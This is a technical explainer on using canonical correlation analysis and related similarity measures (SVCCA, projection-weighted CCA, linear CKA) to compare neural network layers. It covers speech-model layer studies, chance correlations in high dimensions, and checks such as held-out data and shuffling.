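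But CCA with labels doesn't use the network's own classification layer, so it finds the directions that a linear layer could use to tell the classes apart, whether or not this network uses them. If the layer in the two-feature example gave h₂ a weight of zero, it would use only the direction (1, 0) and be right 69% of the time, but CCA would still return (1, −0.8). Even in an untrained network, CCA would find whatever class information the features happened to contain.

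### Logits

The network's own logits depend on the feature directions its classification layer uses. They are linear in the penultimate features, so CCA can reproduce each one perfectly. Conversely, any weighted sum of features with a canonical correlation of 1 must equal a weighted sum of logits plus a constant. If the features' covariance matrix is invertible, the canonical vectors with a correlation of 1 therefore span the same subspace as the class weight vectors.

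This is not quite the read subspace, because it may also contain the direction that raises all logits together. In the toy classifier from the beginning, z₁ = 2h₁ + h₃ and z₂ = h₃. CCA with these two logits finds two directions with a correlation of 1, which span h₁ and h₃, although only h₁ affects the probabilities. Subtracting each example's mean logit from its logits leaves h₁ and −h₁, and CCA then finds only h₁. The subtraction is necessary even if the common direction is as weak as Zöngür and colleagues found it to be in trained networks, because whitening scales it up to the same variance as the other directions.

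After the subtraction, CCA returns exactly the read subspace. We could have computed this subspace from the weight matrix, so the result is useful as a test of the software rather than as a finding. If a correlation is clearly below 1, something has gone wrong. For example, the rows of the two tables may not match, the features may come from the wrong layer, or an earlier step may have removed a direction that the classification layer uses. Because all the correlations are equal, only the subspace is meaningful, not the individual directions CCA returns within it.

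In earlier layers, the logits depend nonlinearly on the activations, so the correlations are more informative. Raghu and colleagues used them to find where in a network representations of a class appear. They compared different layers of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the logits of five classes, one logit at a time. The classes were fire truck, two breeds of terrier, husky and Eskimo dog. They first applied a Fourier transform to the convolutional layers, because the covariance matrices would otherwise have been too large.

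When the second view is a single logit, CCA finds only one canonical pair. It then amounts to linear regression, as *Canonical Correlation Forests* points out, and measures how well the best weighted sum of a layer's activations predicts the logit. Raghu and colleagues found that the fire truck logit became predictable in much earlier layers than the dog logits. The curves for the two terriers were nearly the same, as were those for the husky and the Eskimo dog. The researchers concluded that the fire truck was easier for the network to learn and that the correlations reflect how similar the classes look.

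The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a plot of five classes in one network. Similar curves also do not show that the network uses the same directions for both breeds, because a layer could predict the husky and Eskimo dog logits equally well from two quite different weighted sums. To check whether the directions match, one would have to compare the canonical vectors as well as the correlations.

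### The input

When the second view is the input, CCA finds the directions in the features that correlate most strongly with linear combinations of the pixel values. These directions do not necessarily encode the class. Using the input requires neither labels nor another network. For a CIFAR-10 image, this view consists of 3,072 numbers, from 32 × 32 pixels in three colours.

A linear network shows the problem most clearly. If the features are h = Ax for an input x, then any weighted sum of features is also a weighted sum of pixels:

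a·h = (Aᵀa)·x

Every canonical correlation is therefore 1, in every layer and whatever the network has learned, so CCA cannot rank the directions. A real network has nonlinear steps between its layers, which lower the correlation for some directions. The top directions are then those that a weighted sum of pixels predicts best, such as overall brightness. Class directions are unlikely to be among them, because a weighted sum of pixels cannot reliably tell apart classes such as cats and dogs.

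Suppose the input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they agree. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ correlates with the class. A network can solve the task by computing the product x₁x₂, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they do not. Let its penultimate features be x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and let the classification layer use only the product. CCA between these features and the input finds x₁ and x₂, both with a correlation of 1, and misses the product. Keeping only these two directions would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%.

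Zhang and Gaynanova (2018), in *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data*, give a general analysis of when CCA finds class directions. They had two sets of RNA measurements from the same colorectal tumours and wanted to know which connections between them were related to the type of cancer. They prove that if the two views are uncorrelated within each class, CCA finds the LDA directions of both, as it would if the second view were the labels. With two classes, the canonical correlation is the product of the two views' correlations with the label. In the earlier example of networks with uncancellable noise, these correlations are 0.89 and 0.45, which gives the canonical correlation of 0.4.

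If the views also share q factors unrelated to the class, there are K−1+q canonical pairs, and the class directions may not come first, as in the brightness example. This result is difficult to apply to features and input because the network computes its features from the input, so the two usually remain closely related even among images of a single class.

Networks with strong neural collapse are an exception. Their features hardly vary within a class, so almost all the directions in which they still vary are class directions, and CCA has to return these even if they correlate only weakly with the pixels.

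The projection test of Moreau and colleagues keeps only chosen directions and measures the network's accuracy. Nobody seems to have repeated it with the raw input as the second view, though this would be easy to do. By the reasoning above, keeping the top K−1 directions should give lower accuracy when the second view is the input than when it is another network, except perhaps after strong neural collapse.

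### Speech models

Much of the work that applies CCA to inputs and labels comes from speech research. Models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn from recordings without transcripts. Convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a sequence of short frames, and 12 or 24 transformer layers process it. The model is trained to identify what belongs in hidden frames.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with mel filter bank features, a standard description of sound by its energy in 80 frequency bands, on about 150,000 frames. In the smaller model, the correlation rose over the first few layers. In the larger ones, it was above 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer. The models had apparently learned to compute something close to these hand-designed features.

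They also compared the features of whole words with GloVe vectors, which represent a word's meaning based on the texts it appears in. The correlation was highest in layers 7 and 8 of the 12-layer model and in layers 14 to 16 of a 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of speech. To study phones (individual speech sounds) and word identity, they clustered the features and measured the mutual information between clusters and labels instead of using CCA.

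In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) used one-hot labels for 39 phones and 500 words as the second view. They examined 11 models on about 7,000 phone segments and 7,000 word segments. To avoid overfitting, they fitted the canonical vectors to 80% of each sample, tuned the regularisation on another 10% and computed the score on the rest. Each published score is an average over nine such runs. To combine the directions into one score, they used a variant of CCA introduced by Morcos and colleagues, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the features.

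In wav2vec 2.0, phone and word scores peaked in the intermediate layers and fell towards the top. In HuBERT, they were highest in later layers. The scores changed little from layer to layer in a model with random weights, so the architecture alone could not explain these trends.

These results illustrate the difference between information that a layer could use and information that the network does use. CCA found directions that correlate with phone labels, even though the models were not trained on those labels and had no classification layer for phones.

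The scores helped predict which layers would be useful for other tasks. Across ten combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between a layer's word score and its performance averaged 0.90. Layers can also be chosen by training a model on all of them and seeing which it weights most, but the rank correlation for this method was only 0.66. However, training a speech recogniser on either layer 22 or layer 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model failed to converge, even though both layers had a fairly good phone score of 0.6. Pasad and colleagues note that performance also depends on the model that uses the features and on how well its training goes.

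wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have different training objectives, but HuBERT also goes through several rounds of training, each of which uses clusters of features from the previous round as its targets. To separate the effects of the objective and the repeated training, Huo and Dunbar (2025) trained HuBERT with each model's objective and compared the results after one and two rounds in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. With either objective, the word score peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6 and 7 after one round and at about 0.66 in layer 9 after two. The correlation with the speaker's identity fell in the final layers.

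A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds together still resembled HuBERT after its first round, so the extra training time was not the reason. A third round of HuBERT training raised the word score again.

A high word score does not necessarily show that a model represents words as such, because a word's phones are often enough to identify it. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested this with linear classifiers instead of CCA. After the researchers removed most of the linear information about the current phoneme, the classifiers still identified words with more than 90% accuracy in the best layers. Removing information about three-phoneme sequences substantially reduced accuracy for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy remained well above the baseline.

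The second view can also contain probabilities instead of strict categories. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (2023) represents each word by 45 probabilities, one for each part of speech, estimated from how often the word has that role in tagged text. CCA handles these probabilities the same way as one-hot labels.

### Recent models without a speech encoder

Most language models that accept speech first pass it through a separately trained encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two models without one, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small. Gemma cuts the sound wave into windows of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and applies a single linear map to each. The output of this map, layer 0, had very low similarity to log-mel features, but by layer 3 the similarity had reached 0.95.

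The low starting value depends heavily on the choice of input variables. Layer 0 is a linear function of the sound wave, so every canonical correlation would have been 1 if the second view had been the raw samples. Mel features are a nonlinear function of the same samples. For instance, turning a sound wave upside down reverses the sign of any weighted sum of its samples but leaves the energy in every frequency band unchanged. The model's features can correlate with these energies only after a few nonlinear layers.

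After that, Gemma followed much the same order as the older speech models. Its similarity to phone labels peaked at layer 8 and its similarity to word labels at layer 9, and then both fell quickly. Inkling-Small's peaks were at layers 7 and 9. From layer 10, both models became more similar to vectors that represent the meaning of the whole sentence.

*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) used linear classifiers on Gemma and found a similar order, with phone identity most accessible around layers 8 to 12. This agreement makes it less likely that the order comes from how CCA scores are calculated. But not every speech model loses phone information towards the top. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025), which includes models built on an alternative to the transformer, found that similarity to phone labels rose with depth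 and peaked at or near the final layer.

These studies describe how information changes from layer to layer, but none tests whether the model's output depends on the directions CCA found, as a projection test would.

### Canonical correlation and compression

Information theory offers a reason to keep the directions that correlate most with a second view. The information bottleneck is the problem of compressing one set of variables while keeping as much information as possible about another. If h is the set to compress, t the compressed version and g the second view, the aim is to minimise

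I(h; t) − β I(t; g)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much information about g is worth. Chechik, Globerson, Tishby and Weiss solved this problem for Gaussian variables in 2005, a result known as the Gaussian information bottleneck. The best compression consists of canonical variates with added noise. A direction with canonical correlation ρ is worth keeping only if β is greater than 1/ρ². As β increases, a direction with a correlation of 0.9 therefore enters at 1.23 and one with a correlation of 0.5 at 4.

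The order makes sense because the canonical correlations of two Gaussian views determine their mutual information, as Karakasis and Saad explain. Each pair with correlation ρ contributes −½ log(1 − ρ²), so the pairs with the highest correlations contribute the most.

The user chooses the second view, and the theory then determines which directions to keep. The compression favours class information if the second view is the labels or another classifier's logits, and whatever information about the input the features still contain if it is the input.

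It also relies on the variables being Gaussian. In the example with inputs x₁ and x₂, the input fully determines the product x₁x₂ and shares one bit of information with it. But the product's correlation with the input is zero, so a compression based on canonical correlations would discard the only feature that the classifier uses.

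## How does this use of CCA differ from SVCCA and later similarity measures?

Most researchers who apply CCA to neural networks want to measure how similar two layers are, which requires the canonical correlations but not the canonical vectors. Moreau and colleagues keep the vectors because they want to know which directions the networks share. Researchers can ignore a direction with little variance as noise when they compute a similarity score, but not when they search for the read subspace, because the classification layer may depend on that direction.

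### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA to compare any two layers, whether they come from different networks, different depths of one network or different moments in its training. It has three steps:

1. Apply PCA to each layer's activations and keep the top directions that together hold 99% of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the two reduced sets.
3. Average the canonical correlations. If the smaller reduced set has m directions, the score is (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ)/m.

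SVCCA first removes low-variance directions because CCA alone does not measure how important a direction is to the original layer. Raghu and colleagues found that many low-variance directions in neural networks are mainly noise. Without the first step, these would count as much as the other directions in the average correlation.

A single number makes it easy to compare many pairs of layers. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at many points during training with every layer of the finished network. Apart from the very top layers, those closest to the input reached their final form first. This suggested that freezing the lower layers one after another, while the upper layers continue to learn, could reduce the computation needed for training.

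SVCCA also produces canonical vectors, and Raghu and colleagues used them to show that 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer give nearly full accuracy. Moreau and colleagues based their projection test on that experiment, but most later work adopted only SVCCA's similarity score.

### What the variance cut can remove

Before applying CCA, Moreau and colleagues discard 0.01% of the variance, whereas SVCCA discards 1%.

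Suppose two networks each have two uncorrelated features. The first encodes the class, has a variance of 1 and has a correlation of 0.9 between the networks. The second doesn't affect the prediction, has a variance of 100 and has a correlation of 0.3. CCA alone ranks the class feature first. But the second feature holds 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA with a 99% variance threshold drops the class feature before running CCA and gives a similarity score of 0.3. With a threshold of 99.99%, it would keep both features.

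The result also depends on units, because the cut relies on PCA. If we multiply the first feature by 20 in both networks and adjust the class weights to match, its variance becomes 400, so SVCCA keeps both features and the score rises to 0.6. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect in real networks. The SVCCA score between a batch normalisation layer and the layer before it was slightly below 1. Batch normalisation rescales each feature, which should not change a canonical correlation, but the rescaling had changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

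The example is extreme, and the cut did little harm in the experiment with 25 directions because it kept those directions. The risk is greater for rare classes, since a direction that separates one rare class from the others can have little variance when few examples differ along it. Even the lighter cut would remove a class direction with less than 0.01% of the variance.

### Projection-weighted CCA

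Morcos and colleagues objected to the last step of SVCCA, which takes a plain average of the canonical correlations. They compared a layer at various points in training with the same layer at the end, using a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks for two collections of text. Many of the correlations were still changing long after the networks' performance had levelled off. The directions that were still changing were apparently unnecessary for good performance, but they lowered the average.

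In a second experiment, Morcos and colleagues ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through. They took the 100 canonical vectors with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest, and measured how well each group correlated with the layer at other points in training. The top 100 remained stable throughout training, while the bottom 100 soon lost their correlation. They concluded that the stable directions carry the signal and the others are probably noise.

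The experiment compares the network with itself at a different time, so it shows that CCA can pick out lasting directions without a second network. The researchers chose the groups by their stability up to the halfway point, so only the second half of training tests this. Stability also doesn't show that the classification layer uses a direction, since a direction that records brightness could appear early and stay too.

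To give important directions more influence, Morcos and colleagues replaced the average with a weighted one:

score = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨yᵢ, hⱼ⟩|

Here yᵢ is the list of values that the i-th canonical variate takes over the data, scaled to length one, and hⱼ is the list of values of the j-th feature. The weight αᵢ is large if the variate accounts for much of the original features. In the example with two features, the weights are proportional to the standard deviations, 1 and 10, so the score is (1 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3)/11, or about 0.35. The class direction is still included, but with only a tenth of the other direction's weight. The weights come from one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score.

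Morcos and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which two networks shared some dimensions and had independent noise in the rest. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain average fell sharply, although the networks still shared the same signal. SVCCA was more stable, and the weighted average was the most stable of the three.

They then used the score to compare groups of networks. Networks that had learned the true CIFAR-10 labels were more similar to each other in their later layers than networks that had memorised random labels. Wider networks were also more similar to each other than narrower ones. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance (one minus the score) was −0.96. A score suits these questions because they are about whole layers.

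### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed comparing networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from the similarities between examples instead of from the features. For each network, linear CKA takes the dot product between the centred feature vectors of every pair of examples. This gives a table of similarities for each network, and linear CKA measures how well the two tables agree.

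CKA looks quite different from CCA, but the two are closely related. Let λᵢ be the variance of the i-th principal component of the first network's features, λ′ⱼ the variance of the j-th component of the second's, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between these two components over the data. If the smaller set has d features, then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ² / d

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼλ′ⱼ²)

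CCA and CKA both add up the same squared correlations, but CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two variables being correlated. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as very similar to CCA with extra variance terms. Kornblith and colleagues show that if you add a constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix before whitening, a suitably normalised CCA score approaches linear CKA as the constant grows.

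In the example with two features, the scores differ widely:

| Score | Original features | First feature multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SVCCA with a 99% cut | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.77 |

The networks make the same predictions in both columns. Before the rescaling, the class feature barely affects the CKA score because the feature's weight depends on the product of two small variances. After the rescaling, the class feature accounts for most of the score.

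Besides pointing to the similar principal components of separately trained networks, Kornblith and colleagues argue for taking variance into account because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also prove that any score unchanged by all invertible linear maps becomes uninformative when a layer has at least as many features as there are examples. If N examples have N linearly independent features, some weighted sum of the features can produce any list of N numbers. Two such layers can therefore produce the same lists, so every canonical correlation is 1 whatever the networks have learned. Chance correlations become a problem well before the number of features reaches the number of examples.

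The objection is serious for convolutional layers, which can have more neurons than the training set has images. It matters much less for the experiments of Moreau and colleagues, who computed CCA on 64 features from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and on 128 features from 13,000 segments of sensor data.

### Matching layers

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random start. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With a good similarity score, this should be the layer at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 11.1% with projection-weighted CCA and 9.9% with SVCCA. Averaging squared correlations raised SVCCA's result to 15.1%, but other variance thresholds did not help. Mean canonical correlation found the correct layer 1.4% of the time, below the roughly 10% expected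 from guessing.

CCA-based scores did much better in the same test on Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten models to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders at four points within each sublayer. The accuracy of projection-weighted CCA ranged from 87.0% to 96.1%, and that of linear CKA from 73.6% to 95.6%. All layers of these models have the same width, and the researchers had about 75,000 tokens to compare. CCA-based scores can therefore match layers well under some conditions, even though they failed on the convolutional networks.

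CCA can find the right directions even when it fails to match layers. If several layers of a network contain the class information in linear form, the top canonical vectors for every pair of these layers could be class directions, even though the average over all directions does not indicate the layers' depth.

### Which scores track lost accuracy?

A layer can also lose information that matters while its similarity score barely changes. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) examined this with BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to tell positive from negative film reviews. The classifier's accuracy was about 80% with all components.

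They then tested how much they had to delete before the score clearly changed. Their threshold was the typical distance between two networks with different random starts. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when accuracy had fallen to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Projection-weighted CCA crossed it at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. A third measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. It crossed the threshold at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%.

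*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. CKA crossed the threshold after about 99% of the components were deleted.

Projection-weighted CCA can be too sensitive to a network's random start. When two BERT models had different random starts, it scored their seventh layers as less similar to each other than one model's seventh layer was to any other layer of that model. Ding and colleagues suggest that the random start mostly affects unimportant components, to which CCA gives too much weight.

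For a more systematic comparison, they calculated the rank correlation between each score's distances and the differences in accuracy. The results for the language models were:

| What varied between the models | Measure of accuracy | Projection-weighted CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted components and random start | Film reviews | 0.870 | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Layer depth and random start | Film reviews | 0.829 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
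| Random start of fine-tuning | Unusual test sentences | 0.568 | 0.462 | 0.551 |

So the best score depends on what varies. Projection-weighted CCA best tracked the accuracy lost when components were deleted, which is the result most relevant to finding a read subspace. Procrustes distance was never far behind the best score. On a harder set of language tests, in which both pre-training and fine-tuning varied, no score had a rank correlation above 0.25. Ding and colleagues could not compute projection-weighted CCA for the image networks because the layers had more neurons than there were examples.

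### Where CCA-based scores stand now

Larger benchmarks have since made CCA-based scores look weaker overall, though not useless. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests, with 14 kinds of network and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Most of the tests use the penultimate features, taken from the last hidden layer. No measure ranked first in every case. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The CCA-based measures generally did worse than most other groups.

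Whether SVCCA or projection-weighted CCA did better depended on the test. Among ResNet18 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, SVCCA perfectly separated those with different proportions of random training labels, scoring 1.00 against 0.81 for projection-weighted CCA. But when the networks differed in how much they could rely on an artificial shortcut in the images, SVCCA scored only 0.55 and projection-weighted CCA scored 0.99.

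One of the tests is closely related to the question of which directions a classifier uses. It checks whether networks with less similar features also give less similar probabilities. For the same ResNet18, the rank correlation was 0.13 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.21 for SVCCA and 0.30 for CKA, and no measure exceeded 0.45. One would expect low correlations if much of the variation in the features lies along directions that the classification layer does not use, since all these measures include such directions.

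Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well similarity measures separate families of vision models. Their 35 models had different architectures and were trained on the same ImageNet images, some with labels and some without. For each measure they calculated d′, the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread. The d′ was 3.91 for linear CKA, 1.55 for projection-weighted CCA and 1.02 for SVCCA.

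Wu and colleagues attribute the low values to CCA's invariance to linear maps, which hides differences in how networks arrange the same information. They leave open whether the models share this information or the measures are poor. If the models do share it, a low d′ is encouraging for anyone looking for common class directions, since every family that classifies well should have them.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores, including CKA, rise with the width of the networks even if their features are unrelated. Reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers raises the scores further, particularly for deep networks. Correcting for both effects removed most of the evidence from CKA-like scores that large models are converging. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural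 Networks* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that recording only some of the neurons distorts both SVCCA and CKA.

CKA is now more common than SVCCA. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which studies models that have supposedly forgotten part of their training data, says that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks with different random starts. The paper calculates both, and the models score as more similar to ones retrained without the data under SVCCA than under CKA. New measures also often extend CKA, such as those Khandaita and Gerken (2026) use in *From Layers to Networks* to compare several layers at once. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) still applies SVCCA, to language models, and keeps a cutoff such as 99%, but it adds up transformed correlations instead of averaging them.

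### From a score back to directions

Even a perfect similarity score could not identify the read subspace, because it does not show which directions agree. Suppose two CIFAR-10 networks have 64 penultimate features each, and nine of their canonical correlations are 1 while the rest are 0. The mean is 9/64, or about 0.14, whether the nine shared directions are the ones the classification layers read or nine that they do not use. A mean of 1 would guarantee that the networks share the class directions, but only because they would share every direction.

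Weighting by variance does not solve this problem. A high CKA score shows that the directions with the most variance largely agree, which is useful only if the classifier uses those directions. Moreau and colleagues expect their conclusion to extend to projection-weighted CCA and CKA because class directions tend to have high variance in trained classifiers, but they did not test this. The expectation fails in the two-feature example, where the class direction has low variance.

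*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves a more general limit, which is that SVCCA, like CKA, depends only on the features. Replacing a network's classification layer with one that uses entirely different directions would not change the score. It would not change the canonical vectors either when the second view is another network's features. But canonical vectors specify a subspace, so one can run a projection test on it, which is impossible with a score alone.

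Kornblith and colleagues broke CKA down into its components to compare two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random starts. For each principal component of one network, they checked whether the other network's similarity table acted on it in the same way. In the 64-feature penultimate layer, the two tables acted similarly on a subspace of about ten dimensions, made up mainly of the components with the most variance. They note that ten is also the number of classes. This match is consistent with the idea that trained networks share their class directions, but the number of dimensions alone cannot show that the classification layer uses these particular ones.

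## When does CCA report directions that are not there?

CCA always returns as many canonical pairs as the smaller set has variables, even if the two sets are unrelated. It picks the weights that give the highest correlation in the recorded data, so with many features and few examples it finds weighted sums that correlate by chance.

### Why unrelated data correlate

The values that one feature takes over n examples form a vector in n-dimensional space. The weighted sums of p features fill a p-dimensional subspace, and those of the q variables in the second view fill a q-dimensional one. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024) explain in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* that the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between these two subspaces.

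If p + q is larger than n, the two subspaces share at least p + q − n dimensions, and that many canonical correlations equal 1. For the same reason, two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space share at least a line, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) stress in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* that this happens whatever process generated the data. If we compare two networks with 512 features each on 1,000 images, at least 24 correlations will equal 1, even if one network outputs random noise.

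With more examples, the correlations fall below 1 but can stay far from zero. Take two independent Gaussian sets with p variables each, and let c = p/n be less than one half. If p and n are large, the largest squared canonical correlation is close to

ρ₁² ≈ 4c(1 − c)

This is the upper end of the Wachter distribution, which describes the whole range of squared correlations that chance produces. With 64 features and 10,000 examples, c is 0.0064, so ρ₁² is about 0.025 and ρ₁ about 0.16. With 512 features and 2,048 examples, c is 0.25, so ρ₁² is 0.75 and ρ₁ about 0.87. If the sets have different sizes, with x = p/n and y = q/n, the general formula gives

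ρ₁ ≈ √(x(1 − y)) + √(y(1 − x))

Moreau and colleagues had enough data to keep the chance level low, at about 0.07 for their CIFAR-10 networks and about 0.20 for their SHL networks.

The features need not be Gaussian, because *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) gives a version of the result for other distributions, provided that extreme values are rare enough. Dependence between examples is a bigger problem. The SHL segments are one-minute recordings from a single person, and neighbouring minutes often belong to the same journey. The segments therefore hold less information than the same number of independent ones, and the true chance level is probably above 0.20.

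### What happens to real correlations

A shortage of examples also distorts correlations that are real. Bykhovskaya and Gorin give formulas for two Gaussian sets that share a single signal. The table applies them to the two cases above:

| | 64 features, 10,000 examples | 512 features, 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Largest correlation by chance | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Weakest true correlation that stands out from chance | 0.08 | 0.58 |
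| Value that CCA reports for a true correlation of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Angle between the estimated and true canonical variates | 3.5° | 28° |

In the second case, a true correlation of 0.5 is not visible in the list of canonical correlations. A true correlation of 0.8 stands out, but CCA overestimates it and finds a noticeably wrong direction.

Song and colleagues simulated two sets of 20 variables with three true correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even with 200 samples, ten times the number of variables in each set, they could not tell by eye how many correlations were real, because the chance level given by the formula is 0.6, higher than the weakest true correlation.

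*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* reports an attempt to replicate a link between patients' brain connectivity and their symptoms. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but they were not statistically significant, and they fell to about zero on held-out patients. The analysis had only about 1.3 patients per variable. As in the original study, the researchers had also used the same patients before running CCA to select the 150 connectivity measures, out of about 30,000, that correlated best with the symptoms. Selecting neurons in this way, by their correlation with the second view, would cause the same problem.

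### Held-out data

The simplest check is to compute the canonical vectors on one part of the data and measure the correlations on another. If the two sets of variables are unrelated, each held-out correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is now the number of held-out examples. With 2,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation is about 0.02, regardless of the number of features.

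Held-out correlations slightly underestimate the true correlation, because the estimated weights always miss the best pair of weighted sums by a little, and no other pair can have a higher true correlation. In the simulations in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024), cross-validation underestimated the true correlation about as much as the original sample overestimated it. The two values therefore give a rough range for the true correlation.

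For neural networks, the held-out examples should ideally be ones that neither network saw in training. Two networks that have memorised the same labels can agree more closely on their training images than on new ones. This extra agreement is real, but adding more training images to the CCA does not reveal that it is limited to the training set.

Any preprocessing fitted on one part of the data must be applied unchanged to the other. *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships* reports highly inconsistent results from running PCA separately on the two parts. Each canonical weight applies to a particular principal component, and a second PCA can reorder or rotate the components.

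### Shuffled pairings

Another check is to shuffle the rows of one table, so that the features of one image line up with the second view of another, and run CCA again. Any remaining correlation is due to chance. Gröger and colleagues turned this into a general method for similarity scores. In their simulations they shuffled 200 times and took roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

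max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

where s is the original score and 1 is its maximum. For example, if s is 0.91 and τ is 0.87, the calibrated score is only about 0.3. Calibration cannot help when p + q exceeds n, because the shuffled data then also give correlations of 1.

This correction removed most of the evidence that models converge. In comparisons between language and vision models, it lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the upward trend in SVCCA also disappeared. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score based only on whether two networks give an example the same nearest neighbours.

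If researchers search many pairs of layers and report the best match, they have to repeat the search for each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this by applying the same shuffle to every layer of a model and then taking the maximum over all the pairs again.

*Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) shows that simple shuffling works for the first canonical correlation but is too lenient for later ones. If only the first correlation is real, the second is the largest of the chance correlations, but a simple test compares it with the second largest in the shuffled data. Winkler and colleagues remove the canonical variates whose correlations have already passed, shuffle what is left and compare the next correlation with the largest one in that shuffled data. They stop at the first correlation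 that fails.

There is also a classical test that needs no shuffling, but *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* notes that it requires strictly Gaussian variables and is sensitive to outliers. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so their features are far from Gaussian.

Shuffling assumes that examples are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as minutes of one journey or words of one document, shuffling them individually makes the estimated chance level too low. The shuffle should then move each group as a whole.

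Shuffling only within classes preserves what the two views share through the class and breaks the other links between them. A class direction keeps its correlation, while a direction that records brightness falls to the chance level if brightness does not differ between classes. This requires labels, but it can separate these two kinds of direction, whereas an ordinary shuffle breaks the correlation of both.

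### Fewer dimensions or more data

Chance correlations grow with the number of dimensions CCA can search, so one remedy is to remove some dimensions first, as SVCCA does. Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA for this reason. Song and colleagues prove that adding a principal component never lowers any estimated correlation. They simulated 30 samples of two sets of 20 variables, where the sets shared three signals and each had two stronger signals of its own. Keeping five components worked best, because CCA overestimated the correlations with more components and lost part of the shared signal with fewer.

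Ridge regularisation is a gentler alternative. It adds a constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, so that CCA maximises

aᵀC₁₂c / √(aᵀ(C₁ + κ₁I)a · cᵀ(C₂ + κ₂I)c)

where I is the identity matrix and κ₁ and κ₂ set the strength. In the computation, (C₁ + κ₁I)^(−1/2) replaces the whitening matrix S₁, and likewise for S₂. A principal component with variance λ then has variance λ/(λ + κ₁) after whitening, instead of 1. If κ₁ is 0.01, a component with variance 1 keeps 0.99, but one with variance 0.0001 keeps only 0.01. Ridge therefore weakens low-variance directions instead of deleting them.

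Ridge CCA maximises a quantity that is not a correlation, so one has to compute the correlations of the resulting sums separately. The results also depend on the features' units, and a strong ridge, like SVCCA's cut, can hide a class direction with low variance. Held-out correlations can guide the choice of κ₁ and κ₂.

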